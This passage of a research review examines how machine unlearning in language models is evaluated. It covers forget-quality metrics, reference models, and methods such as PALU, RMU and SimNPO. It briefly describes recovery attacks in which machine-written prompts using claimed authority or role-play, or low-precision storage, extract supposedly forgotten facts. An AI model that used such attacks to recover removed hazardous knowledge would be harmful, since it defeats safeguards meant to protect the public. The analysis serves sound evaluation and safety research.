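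ICUL's score fell from 0.405 to 0.006 as the forget set grew, even though its gap shrank from 20 to 12 points. The score fell because a test with ten times as many questions can detect much smaller differences. The gaps therefore do not support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based methods break down as the forget set grows. A small forget set makes the test coarse instead. With 40 questions, the gap can change only in steps of 2.5 points, so NPO's 0.919 and RMU's 0.765 are a single step apart.

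These results also show why a truth-ratio score of 1 is a poor target. When the task was to forget two authors, SimNPO was almost indistinguishable from the reference model and scored 0.70. The reference model therefore probably scored close to 0.70 too, so a method that reached 1 would have overshot it.

Gupta and colleagues then had another language model write prompts designed to extract the forgotten facts, for instance by claiming authority or asking the model to play a role. A third model rated how much of the correct answer each response revealed. By this measure, 72.8 per cent of attacks succeeded against NPO, 74.7 per cent against SimNPO and 84.3 per cent against RMU, compared with 87.5 per cent without unlearning.

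It is unclear how much of the 74.7 per cent is memory, because the comparison leaves out the reference model, which could also guess some answers. In the main example, SimNPO's model correctly says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never read about him could guess that from his surname. The rates also depend on a judge that agreed with a human on only seven of ten responses.

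In *OPEN-MMUNLEARNING*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) tested 13 metrics on models that process both images and text, controlling the models' exposure to the target knowledge. The KS test was the best at detecting whether a model had the knowledge, but it was less reliable after the researchers compressed the models or let them relearn.

### PALU and RMU on real facts

Most facts that people want removed are not invented, and then there is usually no reference model. Qian and colleagues tested six methods on facts from MQuAKE, a dataset drawn from the public database Wikidata. They also use the term forget quality, but with a different meaning:

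forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning / accuracy before)

A model that can no longer answer anything scores 100 per cent on forgetting. Preserved performance is the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, divided by the original model's score.

PALU makes the model's most likely tokens equally likely at the points where a sensitive answer begins. With Llama-3.1-8B, it had the highest forget quality, at 93.0 per cent, but kept only 49.9 per cent of the original model's reasoning performance. RMU kept 99.2 per cent of reasoning performance but removed little of the target knowledge. No method combined strong forgetting, intact reasoning and resistance to recovery.

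PALU's 93.0 per cent calls for caution because a model that has lost half its reasoning ability will fail some questions for reasons unrelated to the forgotten facts. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by question type, which gives PALU a forget quality of only 21.0 per cent on direct questions to the same model. The breakdown does not name its dataset.

The researchers also asked indirect questions. To test whether a model has forgotten which country someone was a citizen of, for example, an evaluator can ask for the continent. Results varied widely with the form of the question. For one method, which subtracts a set of weight changes learned from the forget set, forget quality was 63.5 per cent on questions that chain two facts and 27.6 per cent on questions that reason backwards from a false conclusion.

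Recovery attacks showed a similar conflict. Storing the weights at lower precision restored 85.7 per cent of the direct answers that gradient ascent had removed, probably because rounding erases small changes to the weights. It restored 59.2 per cent for RMU and only 4.0 per cent for PALU. PALU's resistance may partly result from the damage to its reasoning, since a model that reasons badly will also answer badly after an attack.

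### Subtracting the general decline

When an edit makes a model worse at everything, its answers on the forget set get worse too. *Confess What You Know* separates this from targeted forgetting with a simple subtraction:

targeted forgetting = (rise in loss on the requested facts) − (rise in loss on the retained facts)

This adjusts for retention within a single run, much as matched retention does between methods. The paper applied it to gradient ascent on facts about 20 TOFU authors. The next table uses the average probability of the correct answer, which started at 0.995 for both retained and requested facts. The last column divides the fall on retained facts by the fall on requested ones.

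| Step | Requested facts | Retained facts | General decline as share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.991 | 5% |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.888 | 31% |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.749 | 44% |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.658 | 49% |

Early steps affected almost nothing but the requested facts. By the end, general decline accounted for about half the fall on those facts, and an evaluator who looked only at them would have attributed the whole fall to forgetting. As with classifiers, the share depends on the scale, and converting the final averages to losses lowers it to roughly 36 per cent.

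The paper then tested unlearning requests that did not match what the model had learned. Some facts about the same authors were in the training data but missing from the request. Their average probability fell from 0.996 to 0.624, hardly more than that of facts about unrelated authors. About nine-tenths of the fall was therefore general decline, and forgetting did not spread from one fact about a person to the next. Someone who cannot see which of their personal details a model has memorised may leave some in place when asking a company to remove them.

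Requests that were too broad did more damage to retained facts. When the forget set also included facts the model had never learned, the probability of the known facts in the set ended at 0.292, about the same as with the narrower request. But the probability of retained facts fell to 0.412, so general decline accounted for about four-fifths of the fall in the known requested facts' probability. Gradient ascent has nothing specific to erase for an unknown fact, and the resulting weight changes overlap heavily with those that harm retained facts.

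The proposed remedy, CONFS, prompts the model for facts about the person and builds the forget set only from answers that the model repeats consistently. In a comparison on TOFU, 54 per cent of the resulting questions were still about facts that the model had not learned, compared with 91 per cent for a simpler way of eliciting facts. The loss on retained facts rose by 0.11 with CONFS and by 3.53 with the simpler method.

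The subtraction does not reveal how much targeted forgetting is right, which still depends on what a retrained model would do.

### Naming a reference model

Yoon and colleagues argue that anyone claiming to have removed the influence of training data should name a reference model and report how far the unlearned model is from it. They point out that several papers have used TOFU without its reference model and judged forgetting by whether the model still answered correctly. This favours methods that block answers, because a model that refuses every question has almost no word overlap with the correct answers, while a retrained model often gives partly correct ones.

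When full retraining is impossible, the recommendation is to use the best available substitute and state what it does and does not approximate. If the forget set entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without the forget set, as TOFU does. The developer can also run a retraining study on smaller models or use a copy of the model saved before it saw the forget set. However, a smaller model may memorise less, and an earlier copy also lacks everything the model later learned from other data.

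A reference model also changes what counts as preserved performance. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions generated by another company's model. Suppose this raised its score on new problems from 60 to 70 per cent. If retraining without the solutions would return the score to 60, correct removal should do the same. A method that kept the score at 70 would look better on a general benchmark even though it had left the data's main benefit in place. Evaluators should test on new problems because a model can refuse to answer the old ones and still keep the skill.

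The strongest reply from safety research is that the reference model may itself be dangerous, as with the virology papers. Li, Pan and colleagues want to limit what an attacker can extract from a model that a company offers to the public, so they aim for low accuracy on hazardous questions, whatever accuracy retraining would give. Their position is close to the case for controlling outputs, but they also want the knowledge removed from the model's representations.

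Yoon and colleagues agree that preventing disclosure is valuable and often sufficient when the goal concerns only outputs. They object only to calling it machine unlearning.

A reference model can still be useful for safety in a relearning test, as the standard for how quickly an edited model should regain hazardous knowledge.
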